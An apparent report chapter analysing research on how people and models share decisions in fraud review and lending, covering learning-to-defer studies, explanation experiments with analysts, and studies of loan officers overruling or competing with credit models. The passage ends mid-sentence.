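Maria is the best choice for every alert, and if she has time for all three, the expected cost is $700. Suppose instead that she and Tom each have time for only one, and the model decides the order alert. Giving Maria the invoice, where she hardly ever errs, and Tom the bank details would bring the expected cost to $1,250. The best assignment gives Tom the invoice and Maria the bank details, at an expected cost of $900, because Tom is nearly as good as Maria on the invoice but much worse on the bank details.

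The model is least certain about the order and the bank details. If the bank divided those two alerts among analysts at random, the expected cost would average $1,850, because the model would decide the $5,000 invoice. If the bank instead sent analysts the two alerts on which the model's expected cost is highest, still dividing them at random, the average would fall to $1,075. That would save $775 without requiring the bank to know the analysts. Matching the alerts to the right analysts would save another $175, bringing the expected cost to $900.

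### Tests with simulated analysts

The hard part is estimating how likely each analyst is to be wrong. Many earlier methods needed every analyst's decision on every past case, but usually only one analyst reviews each alert. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) avoid this requirement in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* by training one model for the whole team. The model learns to predict whether an analyst's decision was right from the details of the case and the analyst's identity, with extra weight on costly mistakes. Data on one analyst can also improve the model's estimates for the others.

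The researchers, mostly from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested the method on a public set of a million artificial bank account applications. The applications were generated from anonymised real ones, and 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and a team of nine analysts and a second model decided on those it flagged.

The nine analysts were simulated. For each one, a formula calculated the probability of error from the details of an application and the alert model's score, and a program then swapped the correct answer for a wrong one with that probability. The assignment system learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst.

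The researchers tried six settings, varying the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake. In one central setting, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrongful refusal. Under the new method, mistakes per 100 alerts cost as much as 3.40 missed frauds. The figure was 3.63 for an existing method called one-vs-all, which models each analyst separately, and 4.0 for random assignment. It was 4.58 if the model decided everything and 4.79 if the bank refused every flagged application.

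The new method was significantly better than one-vs-all in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%. They don't say what this saving is measured against, but it is probably one-vs-all, since the rounded results give an average saving of about 9% against that method, 13% against random assignment and 25% against the model alone.

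The last of these savings looks large because it leaves out the analysts' pay. Under the test's rules, people reviewed about nine-tenths of alerts. In the central setting, roughly 90 reviews saved the equivalent of 1.18 missed frauds, which is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs more than about 76 times as much as a review. The comparison with refusing everything is even less informative, because the researchers built each analyst to do better than that on average.

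The test also did not include any version of the simplest alternative, which is to send uncertain cases to analysts at random. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a study by much of the same team from the year before, included something close to this. It used the same set of applications to create a public dataset with the decisions of 50 simulated analysts, and compared assignment methods in 300 scenarios with different workloads, absences and teams.

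The model refused the 5% of cases with the highest scores, the analysts received the next highest, and the system approved the rest. One method divided the analysts' cases at random. The other two used predictions of each analyst's errors, one assigning cases one at a time and the other optimising over a whole batch. The table averages the reported losses for each team. A missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongful refusal as about 0.05. The model alone had a loss of 918.

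| Simulated team | Random assignment | One case at a time | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 755 | 780 | 778 |
| Standard | 738 | 771 | 780 |
| Strongly swayed by the model's score | 815 | 888 | 796 |
| Relying on few facts | 759 | 758 | 742 |
| Biased against older applicants | 724 | 717 | 699 |

Every method did better than the model alone, but random assignment did best with the mixed and standard teams. Optimising over the whole batch did best only when all the analysts had simple, predictable habits. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate how often each analyst would miss one. Using bad estimates can be worse than assigning cases at random, because the errors systematically send cases to the wrong analysts.

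*A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, the Feedzai team's follow-up by Alves, Leitão and colleagues, also found that the ranking of methods varies significantly with which analysts are available. A bank therefore can't use these results to choose a method unless it knows which simulated team its own staff resemble.

The follow-up reports that the simulated analysts resemble real experts in their consistency and how often they agree with one another. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a model could predict real analysts' mistakes. The simulated analysts' chances of error depend, by design, on facts available to the assignment system, whereas a real analyst's may depend on a telephone call to the customer or how late in the day it is. Simulated analysts also have no information beyond the file, so the tests can't measure the value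 of soft information. The tests also can't show how real analysts would respond to having software choose their cases.

### Scores and explanations for real analysts

Two experiments with the same three professional analysts tested how a model's score and an explanation of that score affect people's decisions. The analysts reviewed payments to a large online retailer. The retailer's system automatically approved 82.1% of payments and refused 3.2%, leaving mostly uncertain ones for people to review.

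The first experiment, in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used 1,300 payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 900 with the score and an explanation. Three widely used methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, each provided explanations for 300 payments. All three list the facts that contributed most to the score, such as the time since the customer's last payment.

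The score made the analysts 25% faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%. Jesus and colleagues report that this improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) then repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. (They mistakenly describe the earlier improvement as significant.) The analysts reviewed 3,500 payments they had not seen before, in seven groups of 500. The fraud rate matched the real one, 15%, and analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. In two of the groups, the payments came with fake explanations, which listed either random facts or plainly irrelevant ones, such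 as the last two digits of an internet address.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
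| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With random facts | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score improved accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points and cut the average time by 28 seconds. Explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, and real explanations did about as well as fake ones.

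The last column is the better measure of what the retailer cares about. With all amounts in dollars,

revenue lost = (3 × frauds approved + 0.8 × legitimate payments refused) / (4 × all legitimate payments)

The weights are estimates, drawn partly from the retailer's data and partly from the analysts. A good customer is worth four times the current payment, because future purchases add three times its value. A wrongful refusal costs 0.8 times the payment, since the customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning. Missing a fraud is 3.75 times as costly as wrongly refusing a payment of the same size.

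Accuracy is as poor a measure here as in sanctions screening. A rule that approved every payment would be 85% accurate, more accurate than any group of analysts. But if all payments were the same size, it would lose about 13% of revenue, compared with roughly 9% for analysts who had the score.

The score's effect on lost revenue was too small to distinguish from chance. Analysts caught about 49% of frauds with or without it, so the gain in accuracy came from fewer wrongful refusals, which cost less than missed frauds. The method adds ten minutes for every escalated payment, and the share of payments escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. If the reported averages include those ten minutes, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

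### Why the conclusion changed

The second experiment changed the fraud rate, the choices available, the measure of success and the sample size at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the 50% fraud rate may have hurt the analysts' performance because they expected far less fraud. When they could see the score, they refused only about a fifth of the payments in that experiment, although half were fraudulent.

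The different mix of payments doesn't explain the reversal by itself. If the analysts in the first experiment had caught the same share of frauds and wrongly refused the same share of legitimate payments in a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been about 77% accurate without the score and 72% with it, so the score would still have looked harmful. Either the analysts behaved differently the second time, or the first result was partly luck. Luck is quite possible, since the first result came from 200 payments in each group and had a p-value of 0.08.

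Neither experiment separates the effect of the score from the effect of practice. Both randomly assigned payments to groups, but every analyst worked first with the data alone, then with the score, then with explanations. Some of the extra speed may have come from practice. The order could also explain why analysts in the second experiment caught only 30–41% of frauds in the groups with explanations, real or fake. Each group contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

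The analysts felt sure of more of their decisions with real explanations (27–36%) than with the score alone (24%), but they didn't escalate fewer payments or make better decisions. In interviews, one analyst said an explanation could point to data worth checking, and another had stopped using explanations that made no sense. They wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been in the past and how these compared with the team's usual practice.

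These results also cast some doubt on how realistic the simulated teams are. In the central setting described earlier, the simulated analysts caught 83% of frauds and wrongly refused 28% of legitimate applications. The three real analysts, working without a score, caught 49% and wrongly refused 19%. The tasks and costs differ, so the numbers needn't match, but a system tuned to the simulated analysts would greatly overestimate how much fraud the real ones caught.

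### Recent work with real reviewers

Studies with more reviewers can randomly assign people, not just cases, to different conditions, which deals with practice effects. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes such a trial in the related field of email security. In it, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI agent's verdicts with brief reasons, and learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

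The agent normally closes emails it classifies as harmless, but in the trial this group checked those too. Its "not malicious" verdicts are more often right, so the review condition is harder to meet for those verdicts.

Radiology has the kind of data that learning to defer requires. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) contains the assessments of 227 professional radiologists on 324 past cases, with and without AI. A similar dataset for fraud would let researchers check whether individual analysts' mistakes are predictable. It would be expensive to build because many analysts would have to review the same alerts.

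Fraud software is moving from lists of contributing facts to case summaries and reasons written by language models. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) lists a controlled study of whether such summaries help reviewers as research still to be done. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates cases and writes up its reasons, but did not formally study analysts using it. It warns against treating a written rationale as a sign that the decision is good. That seems wise, since real analysts felt more confident with explanations that didn't help them.

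### When skills and caseloads change

An assignment system can keep using an outdated estimate of an analyst's ability. Suppose Tom takes a course on payment fraud, and his chance of error on changed bank details falls from 25% to 5%. The best assignment would now give him the bank details and Maria the invoice, reducing the expected cost from $900 to $650. But the system still uses the old figure and sends him no such alerts, so it never collects the decisions it needs to correct that figure.

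Assigning alerts this way can also make a good analyst look bad. Maria is better than Tom on every alert in the example, but when each has time for only one, she gets an alert with a 10% chance of error and he gets one with a 4% chance. A manager who compared their error rates would conclude that Tom was the better analyst. Alves and colleagues warn that this could be unfair to analysts whose employers routinely evaluate their performance. They propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and keep the system's estimates up to date. However, some of those cases will go to the wrong person. Giving Tom the bank details alert before his course, for example, would have cost an extra $350.

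Some methods train the model to concentrate on the cases it will keep and ignore its mistakes on those it will pass to analysts. Alves and colleagues advise against this because the model will then perform worst on the referred cases, and it will have to decide some of them when absences leave too few analysts. They train the model on all cases instead.

Analysts who see only referred cases may also get a false impression of how common fraud is. If a bank installs a better filter that removes most false alarms, fraud makes up a larger share of the remaining alerts. Staff used to the old rate may then approve too many payments, as the three analysts perhaps did when half of the payments were fraudulent. Regular feedback could correct this. The analysts said they receive it in their normal work, but they got none in the experiment.

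An analyst's skill can also vary within a day. *PixSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of fraud in instant payments, cites a method called FALCON that accounts for analysts' fatigue when assigning cases. It also notes that existing methods assign cases in batches or rounds, with no deadline for each decision. This is a serious drawback for instant payments but matters less for trade finance, where a bank usually has days to decide and can sensibly optimise the assignment of a whole day's alerts together.

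All of these remedies depend on learning whether past decisions were right, but blocked transactions, like refused loans, leave gaps in that evidence. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes auditing randomly chosen cases and counting only audits whose outcomes are already known. Cases stay with analysts where these audits don't provide enough evidence to support automation.

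In trade-based money laundering, a bank may never learn which alerts were correct. The simulated tests provided about 2,900 decisions per analyst to learn from, all with known correct answers. In the central setting, about 330 of these were frauds. A bank with ten confirmed laundering cases couldn't reliably estimate one analyst's error rate, let alone decide which analyst on a team should get the next alert.

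## A small-business lender that brought back loan officers

The analysts in the fraud experiments worked from a file and a score, but loan officers at one Chinese lender also interview the borrower before deciding whether to follow the model. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 loans that these officers approved in 2024. These were ordinary business loans, not trade credit. The lender earns interest rather than a margin on goods, so it has no sales of its own to protect. But its officers, like a supplier's credit manager, have to judge small firms whose records may leave out something important.

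### Why the officers came back

The lender is a licensed company in Zhejiang province, founded in December 2015. Experts assessed its applications from 2016 to 2020. From 2021 to mid-2023 a model decided every application without human intervention. Since then the model has made recommendations, and newly hired officers have made the final decisions.

The main reason for the change was a cap on interest rates, which was 24% according to the April 2026 draft of the study. A lender can accept a risky borrower if it can charge enough to cover the losses. If it recovers nothing from borrowers who default, a lender making one-year loans at 24% breaks even, before its own costs, when about 19% of them default. At 36%, it would break even when about 26% default. Under the cap, a model that prices risk correctly has to reject borrowers whose chance of default is between those two figures.

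The company's model rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. The April draft also mentions competition. Nothing in this account suggests the model had become bad at predicting default. The company wanted more approvals, and since the cap applies to loan officers too, the officers could add good loans only by finding rejected applicants who were safer than their records suggested.

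### The current workflow

Applicants use the company's app or website or go to a branch, with help from a customer officer, whose job is to bring in applications. The model then analyses the application along with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry and the applicant's spending. It produces a report that recommends approval or rejection and proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends rejection.

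A loan officer reads the report, then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer. The loan officer then decides whether to lend and on what terms, and records the reasons in writing. Each loan is a credit line, from which borrowers draw four times on average.

The officers offered more generous terms than the model recommended. They approved an average of about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and lent for about 25 months instead of 17.

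The model had recommended rejecting 60.9% of the loans in the study, a figure that is the same in both drafts. The data leave out everyone the officers turned down, so this figure isn't the share of the model's rejections that officers overruled. Suppose the model recommends approving 200 of 1,000 applicants and rejecting the other 800, and officers approve 195 of the first group and 305 of the second. Then 305 of the 500 approved loans, or 61%, go against the model's advice, although the officers have overruled only 38% of its rejections.

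### Measuring the officers' contribution

Chen and colleagues calculate the profit on each loan by adding up the borrower's payments and anything recovered after a default, discounting them at the interbank interest rate, and subtracting the amount lent. They then estimate what the profit would have been on the model's terms:

officer's contribution (%) = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the model's terms) / amount lent

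A contribution of 1% means the officer's terms earned an extra 1,000 yuan for every 100,000 yuan lent. The measure does not subtract the officer's pay.

In the study's worked example, the model recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan and repaid it within the year, earning the lender a profit of 5,933 yuan. Because he used half of the officer's line, Chen and colleagues assume he would also have used half of the model's, or 50,000 yuan, for an estimated profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer therefore added an estimated 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount drawn.

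But the model's line was big enough for the whole 100,000 yuan. If the borrower had drawn all of it at 15.8%, the lender would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would have been −1.05%. That figure may also be wrong, because some borrowers would draw less at a higher rate. In this example, whether the officer appears to have helped or done harm depends on how much we assume the borrower would have drawn.

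The assumption matters because the measure mostly reflects how much the officers lent. In the December draft, Chen and colleagues tested how well four kinds of departure from the model's advice explained the officers' contribution. Changes to the loan amount accounted for 89% of the explanatory power, and changes to the interest rate for about 6%. Changes to the term and approvals against the model's advice accounted for almost none.

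The treatment of defaults is an even bigger problem. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* assumes that any borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the model's. Miao Liu of Boston College, in slides discussing the paper, calls this assumption "most troubling". An officer does the most damage by lending more than the borrower can repay, and the calculation then counts the default against the model, even though the model's smaller loan might have avoided it.

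Suppose the model recommends lending 50,000 yuan, the officer lends 100,000, and the borrower defaults with half the money lost. The officer's loan loses 50,000 yuan and the calculation assigns the model a loss of 25,000, so the officer's contribution is −25%. If the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan and earned the lender 5,000 yuan, the true figure is −55%. There were few defaults, according to the April draft, but a handful of cases like this could change the average substantially.

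### Two drafts with opposite averages

Chen and colleagues reported in December 2025 that loan officers had slightly reduced profit on average, but in April 2026 they reported that the officers had increased it.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit on officers' terms (yuan) | 13,153 | 13,153 |
| Average estimated profit on model's terms (yuan) | 13,377 | 12,109 |
| Mean contribution of officers | −0.495% | +0.209% |
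| Median contribution | 0.020% | 0.177% |
| Loans on which the officer reduced profit | About 48% | About 43% |
| Loans the model recommended rejecting | 60.9% | 60.9% |

The officers' profit and the share of loans approved against the model's advice are the same in both drafts, so the sample probably didn't change. The estimated profit on the model's terms fell by 9.5%, probably because the later draft used a different interest rate for the loans the model recommended rejecting. The December draft used the rate the model proposed for them, which was often very high. In the later draft, Liu assumes these loans would have earned the previous month's average rate. The December draft had already tested this assumption as a robustness check, but reported only its effect on the factors associated with good and bad decisions, not its effect on average profit.

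The size of the change fits this explanation. Officers charged about a fifth less than the model recommended. A fifth off the interest on three-fifths of the loans would cut total interest by about 12%, or somewhat less if the model had proposed smaller amounts for applicants it would have rejected.

There are good arguments for the new rate, since borrowers might have refused the model's rates, and if the company had rejected these applicants, it could have lent the money to others at the usual rate. But the new calculation is inconsistent because it combines the rate other borrowers paid with the defaults of the borrowers the model wanted to reject. If those borrowers defaulted more often than average, the calculation makes following the model look worse than it would have been.

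The company's history suggests another comparison, between making many of these loans and making no loan at all. It brought officers back because it was rejecting so many applicants that it couldn't grow, so it may have been short of approved borrowers rather than money. If so, the officer deserves credit for the entire profit on those loans, or blame for the entire loss. Neither draft reports the average on that basis.

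This choice greatly affects whether the officers are worth employing. They approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024. On the December figures, an officer with that many loans would have cost the company about 177,000 yuan in lost profit, on top of their salary. On the April figures, the same officer would have earned it about 827,000 yuan. Because the interest rate assumed for loans that nobody made determines whether the result is a loss or a gain, we can't tell from the study whether bringing back the officers raised profits.

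### When officers did better or worse

Chen and colleagues are more interested in when officers add value. They looked for soft information in the officers' written reasons, and used other records to identify personal ties, sales pressure, difficult cases and fatigue. The table gives the December draft's estimates of how the officers' contribution differed when each factor was present, in percentage points of the amount lent. All the full-year estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level, as are the half-year estimates marked with an asterisk.

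| Factor | Share of loans | All 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written comment | 26.9% | +0.52 | +0.40* | +0.65* |
| Comment on supply chain | 2.4% | +0.51 | +0.65 | +0.35 |
| Comment on family support | 7.7% | +0.86 | +0.41 | +1.34* |
| Explanation of a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 | +0.42 | +0.84* |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.32* | +0.08 |
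| Officer and borrower from same province | 5.0% | −1.05 | −1.58* | −0.40 |
| Rate no higher than customer officer suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 | −1.58* | −0.59* |
| Officer behind colleagues that day | 55.1% | −0.70 | −0.55* | −1.01* |
| Last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 | −0.91* | −0.23 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.39 | −1.01* | −2.03* |
| Officer new to borrower's industry | 21.6% | −0.68 | −0.43* | −1.34* |
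| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.24 | −0.02 | −0.65* |
| Half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.53* |

The officers' comments show what they can learn in half an hour. One borrower had a pending lawsuit, but as the plaintiff. Another's son was willing to share the interest payments. A third received supply-chain credit from a Shanghai company to pay his suppliers. The credit was secured on the money his customers owed him, and none of this appeared in his online credit report. When a comment mentioned family support, the officer's contribution was about 860 yuan higher per 100,000 yuan lent. The gain from this information was greater when the officer approved a loan the model had recommended rejecting.

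Signs of personal ties and sales pressure were associated with worse results. To create pressure, the company displays each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who had approved fewer loans so far that day than the previous week's average for the same period contributed about 700 yuan less per 100,000 lent. The link with fatigue was weaker. The two time-of-day effects were small, and neither was distinguishable from zero once Chen and colleagues considered all the factors together.

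These estimates describe associations, because the factors were not assigned at random. Some may also be artifacts of the measure, which compares two sets of terms for the same loan. Chen and colleagues argue that this comparison holds the borrower's characteristics constant, but those characteristics still affect the result when officers lend most borrowers more than the model recommends. The extra lending makes money with safe borrowers and loses it with risky ones.

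Suppose officers simply double the model's amount for every borrower, so their judgement is equally crude in every case. Each repaid loan earns 12% and each defaulted loan loses 50%, so the officer contributes 6% on a repaid loan and −25% on a defaulted one. The average contribution is about 4.5% in a group where 5% of borrowers default and 2.9% in a group where 10% default. This gap of about 1.6 points comes entirely from the borrowers' risk and is larger than any full-year estimate in the table.

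This could explain the result for borrowers with loans elsewhere, who may simply be riskier. Chen and colleagues treat these cases as complex because the officer has to consider the borrower's total debt and which lender gets paid first. They conclude that cognitive constraints matter more than ties, sales pressure or soft information. But loans elsewhere account for about nine-tenths of the explanatory power they attribute to cognitive constraints, and fatigue accounts for very little. The gain from family support could also arise because borrowers with supportive families are safer, whether or not officers used the information well.

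The finding on customer officers' suggested rates has a simpler problem. Chen and colleagues think a final rate at or below the suggestion may be a sign of friendship between the two employees. But a lower rate also directly reduces the interest the lender collects, so it lowers the measured contribution whatever the reason for the rate.

The missing rejections create a further bias. An officer who learns that a borrower's family will help can approve the loan and record the family's support. One who learns that the family has cut the borrower off will probably reject the application, which then disappears from the data. Liu expects this to exaggerate the benefit of soft information, while the harm from personal ties and sales pressure could be larger than estimated. He proposes that the researchers count the applications the model would have approved but the officers rejected. He would worry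 little if the share were under 5%, but 20–30% would call for much stronger caveats.

Algorithm aversion is particularly hard to detect in these data. An officer who distrusts the model might approve applicants it would reject or reject applicants it would approve, and as Liu points out, only the approvals appear in the sample. The December draft discusses aversion as a possible drawback of human review and says officers might also overrule the model to prove their worth and keep their jobs, but it has no direct measure of either. The high share of approvals against the model's advice isn't evidence of aversion, since the company hired the officers to approve more loans.

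### When loan quality entered the evaluations

Until mid-2024, the lender paid officers a salary and a bonus that did not explicitly depend on the quality of their loans. On 1 July 2024 it introduced a formal evaluation that gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on those approved in the previous twelve months. An officer who rushed through bad loans to reach a target would now receive a lower evaluation when those loans defaulted.

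Chen and colleagues compare the two halves of the year. After the change, soft information was more strongly linked to better results in the case of family support and, less certainly, lawsuits and long comments. The harm associated with coming from the same province fell from 1.58 points to 0.40, and the figures for low rates and Friday afternoons also fell. One would expect these falls if officers became less willing to do favours or hurry to meet a weekly target.

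However, the harm associated with being behind colleagues nearly doubled. Chen and colleagues don't explain this exception. The new policy gave the number of approvals an explicit weight of one half, and the screen stayed in the meeting room, so officers who fell behind may have felt more pressure than before. Difficult cases and busy hours were also associated with worse results than in the first half. Chen and colleagues suggest that paying attention to loan quality took more mental effort, which left officers more vulnerable to overload.

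This comparison is weaker than the slider experiment because every officer came under the new policy on the same day. The officers were fairly new and may have changed with experience, and business conditions may have changed too. Chen and colleagues also dropped 6,730 loans that hadn't matured when they collected the data. The average approved term was about 25 months, so many loans from 2024 could have counted as matured by December 2025 only if they ended early. Loans from the second half of the year had less time to end, and only 7,113 of them remain in the analysis, compared with 11,374 from the first half. Part of the policy's apparent effect may therefore come from an unusual selection of later loans.

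The lender could still use these results to run a trial, turning off the screen in one office for a month or spreading difficult applications more evenly through the day, to see whether fewer loans went bad.

### Officers without a model's advice

An earlier study of a different Chinese lender shows more clearly how loan officers handle recorded facts, because the officers there had no model to advise them. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, used more than 30,000 loans the company made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random, so differences between officers didn't come from differences in their borrowers. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, and the officers mainly decided whether to lend and how much.

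Officers saw 70 recorded facts about each applicant, such as age, credit history and bank statements. They could also look at photographs of the business and call the applicant, relatives or colleagues. They made calls in about half of the cases.

Liu trained a machine-learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment from the recorded facts alone, then tested it on the rest. To keep total lending from rising, the model reassigned the loan sizes that officers had approved each month, giving the larger loans to borrowers it predicted to be safer, but never more than they had requested. Liu estimates that this would have raised the profit rate by 38%, from 15.6% to 21.5%. A simple linear model would have earned only 13.5%, less than the officers did, so the gain depended on the machine-learning model's ability to combine facts in complicated ways.

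Like Chen and colleagues, Liu had to estimate how loans would have turned out on different terms. His estimate is more convincing because total lending stays the same, so the model can't look better just by lending more. The estimate assumes that the effect of a larger loan on repayment is roughly the same for different borrowers, and it covers only applicants the officers had approved. The model was also trained on loans made after the ones it was judging, but a version trained only on earlier months began to beat the officers by the sixth month.

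To find out why the officers did worse, Liu trained a separate model to imitate each officer's decisions. Splitting categories such as industry into yes-or-no variables gave 205 variables in total. The repayment model used 147 of them, while individual officers relied on 25 to 56. The officers also mostly considered each fact separately, so they missed combinations, such as education mattering more in one industry than in another.

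They also overreacted to alarming figures. Liu called a borrower's information salient if at least one accounting figure was among the worst 5% for all borrowers. Salient information was a real warning sign, found in 28% of borrowers who defaulted and 16% of those who didn't, but officers lent too little to the borrowers who had it. Experience didn't correct this and may have made it worse.

The same alarming figures prompted officers to investigate. They spent an average of 77 minutes on applications with such figures, compared with 68 on others. Liu measured soft information as the part of an officer's decision that the imitation model couldn't explain. This part could reflect the officer's mood as well as knowledge, but it predicted repayment, and did so better for borrowers with alarming figures. A large fall in cash flow may therefore lead an officer both to misjudge the numbers and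 to ask what caused it.

These findings support using officers to gather information and a model to weigh it. Liu tried to combine the two by training the repayment model only on loans handled by the officers best at acquiring soft information. This model did better than one trained on everyone's loans, despite having fewer examples. It apparently learned which recorded facts tended to accompany what those officers discovered, but it couldn't learn about a particular borrower's son or lawsuit.

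Chen and colleagues turned comments from the officers who held the 30-minute interviews into yes-or-no facts, such as whether the family had offered support. The lender could have officers record these facts after each interview, then run the model again before making a decision. This would lose some context, as the old credit agencies' scores did, and an officer who was behind on the screen might record family support that didn't exist. The lender would have to check a sample of the answers with the families.

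## Loan experiments comparing people, algorithms and both

Chen et al. and Liu both had to estimate how loans would have turned out on terms nobody offered. An American car lender avoided much of this problem by randomly assigning each application to a person or an algorithm. Other experiments have tested what happens when people make the final decision with an algorithm's advice. None of these experiments involved trade credit, and the borrowers were mostly individuals rather than companies. The results are still useful for testing the common rule of sending complex cases to experts, which Atradius and Allianz Trade both follow in some form.

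### Random assignment at a car lender

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting at a lender that bids against other lenders for loans arranged by car dealers. In 2013 the lender launched an automated system that could replace its underwriters. From then on, each application had an even chance of going to the system or to a person. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealers were assigned this way, and they led to about 140,000 loans.

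Human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount invested. The algorithm's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. Their default rate was 1.6 points lower, a relative difference of 6.8%, even though the algorithm charged 0.44 points more interest. Charging more would normally leave a lender with riskier borrowers, because safer ones can get a better offer elsewhere.

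Most of the loans had terms that ran past the end of the data, so Jansen and colleagues had to forecast the remaining payments. The forecasts don't seem to explain the profit gap, because it was 2.5 points on the nearly 19,000 loans whose full terms had passed. The algorithm produced about half of the loans, so it didn't earn its higher profit rate by giving up much business.

The algorithm was a fairly simple regression equation, fitted to earlier loans, that used risk factors such as income and credit score. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, with one interest rate for each tier. If borrowers in a tier have an 18% to 28% chance of default, a rival that sets rates more finely can offer the safest ones a lower rate, leaving the lender with more of the riskiest. Part of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from replacing the tiers, and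 underwriters might also have done better if they could see the equation's estimate. The lender didn't try this, so we don't know whether a combination would have beaten the algorithm.

In discussion slides also titled *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) asks for data on rejected applicants, which would help confirm that the assignment was random. She also wonders whether algorithms would do worse where soft information matters more, as in small-business lending. *When Models Fail*, a working paper on car loans, reports large differences in the use of automation both between and within lenders.

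### Incentives and information

Jansen and colleagues give two explanations for the underwriters' worse results. The underwriters had reasons to make loans that were bad for the lender, and they had trouble weighing so many facts at once.

According to Indarte, underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. On a $20,000 loan, the 2.7-point profit gap is worth $540 to the lender. An underwriter who wins a loan by offering overly generous terms can therefore gain while the lender loses, unless the quarterly payment is large enough to prevent this.

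The best evidence of this comes from one of the lender's rules. A high-risk borrower who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. For a car worth $16,000, the threshold was $20,000. An underwriter who wanted to win a high-risk borrower's business had good reason to bid just below that amount.

People made a disproportionate share of the loans just below the 125% threshold, and Jansen and colleagues found that the human-approved borrowers there were unusually risky. The algorithm's profit advantage was 7.5 points on these loans, compared with 2.3 points on loans slightly further from the threshold. Its advantage in three-year default rates was also 8 points larger. An underwriter who just read files badly would make mistakes on both sides of the threshold, so a cluster on one side suggests that incentives influenced the decisions.

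The threshold doesn't explain the whole gap, since the algorithm also did better on loans that weren't near it. But underwriters wanted to win those loans too, and may have offered low rates to do so. If the average dollar stays outstanding for two or three years, an annual interest rate 0.44 points higher adds about one point of profit. Higher rates may therefore account for a third to a half of the algorithm's advantage.

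To test the second explanation, Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by the likely error in a default forecast for that kind of loan, based on more than 15 years of earlier loans. The profit gap was 2.8 points for a loan of average complexity and grew by about one point with each step up the scale (apparently one standard deviation). The gap would be less than one point for a loan two steps below average, which fits the published claim that people and the algorithm performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans.

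The similarity is harder to find when loans are sorted by ordinary risk measures. The table shows how many more points of profit the algorithm earned on each group of borrowers.

| Debt relative to income | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

The algorithm had its largest advantage with the riskiest borrowers, but it also earned 2.64 points more on the safest, close to its average advantage across all loans. A lender that left its safest borrowers to people, because people seemed to do just as well there, could lose a good deal of money.

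Complexity and risk overlap in this measure for a mathematical reason. Suppose a model correctly gives a borrower a probability p of default. If the borrower defaults, the forecast is off by 1 − p, and if the borrower repays, it is off by p. The expected error is therefore

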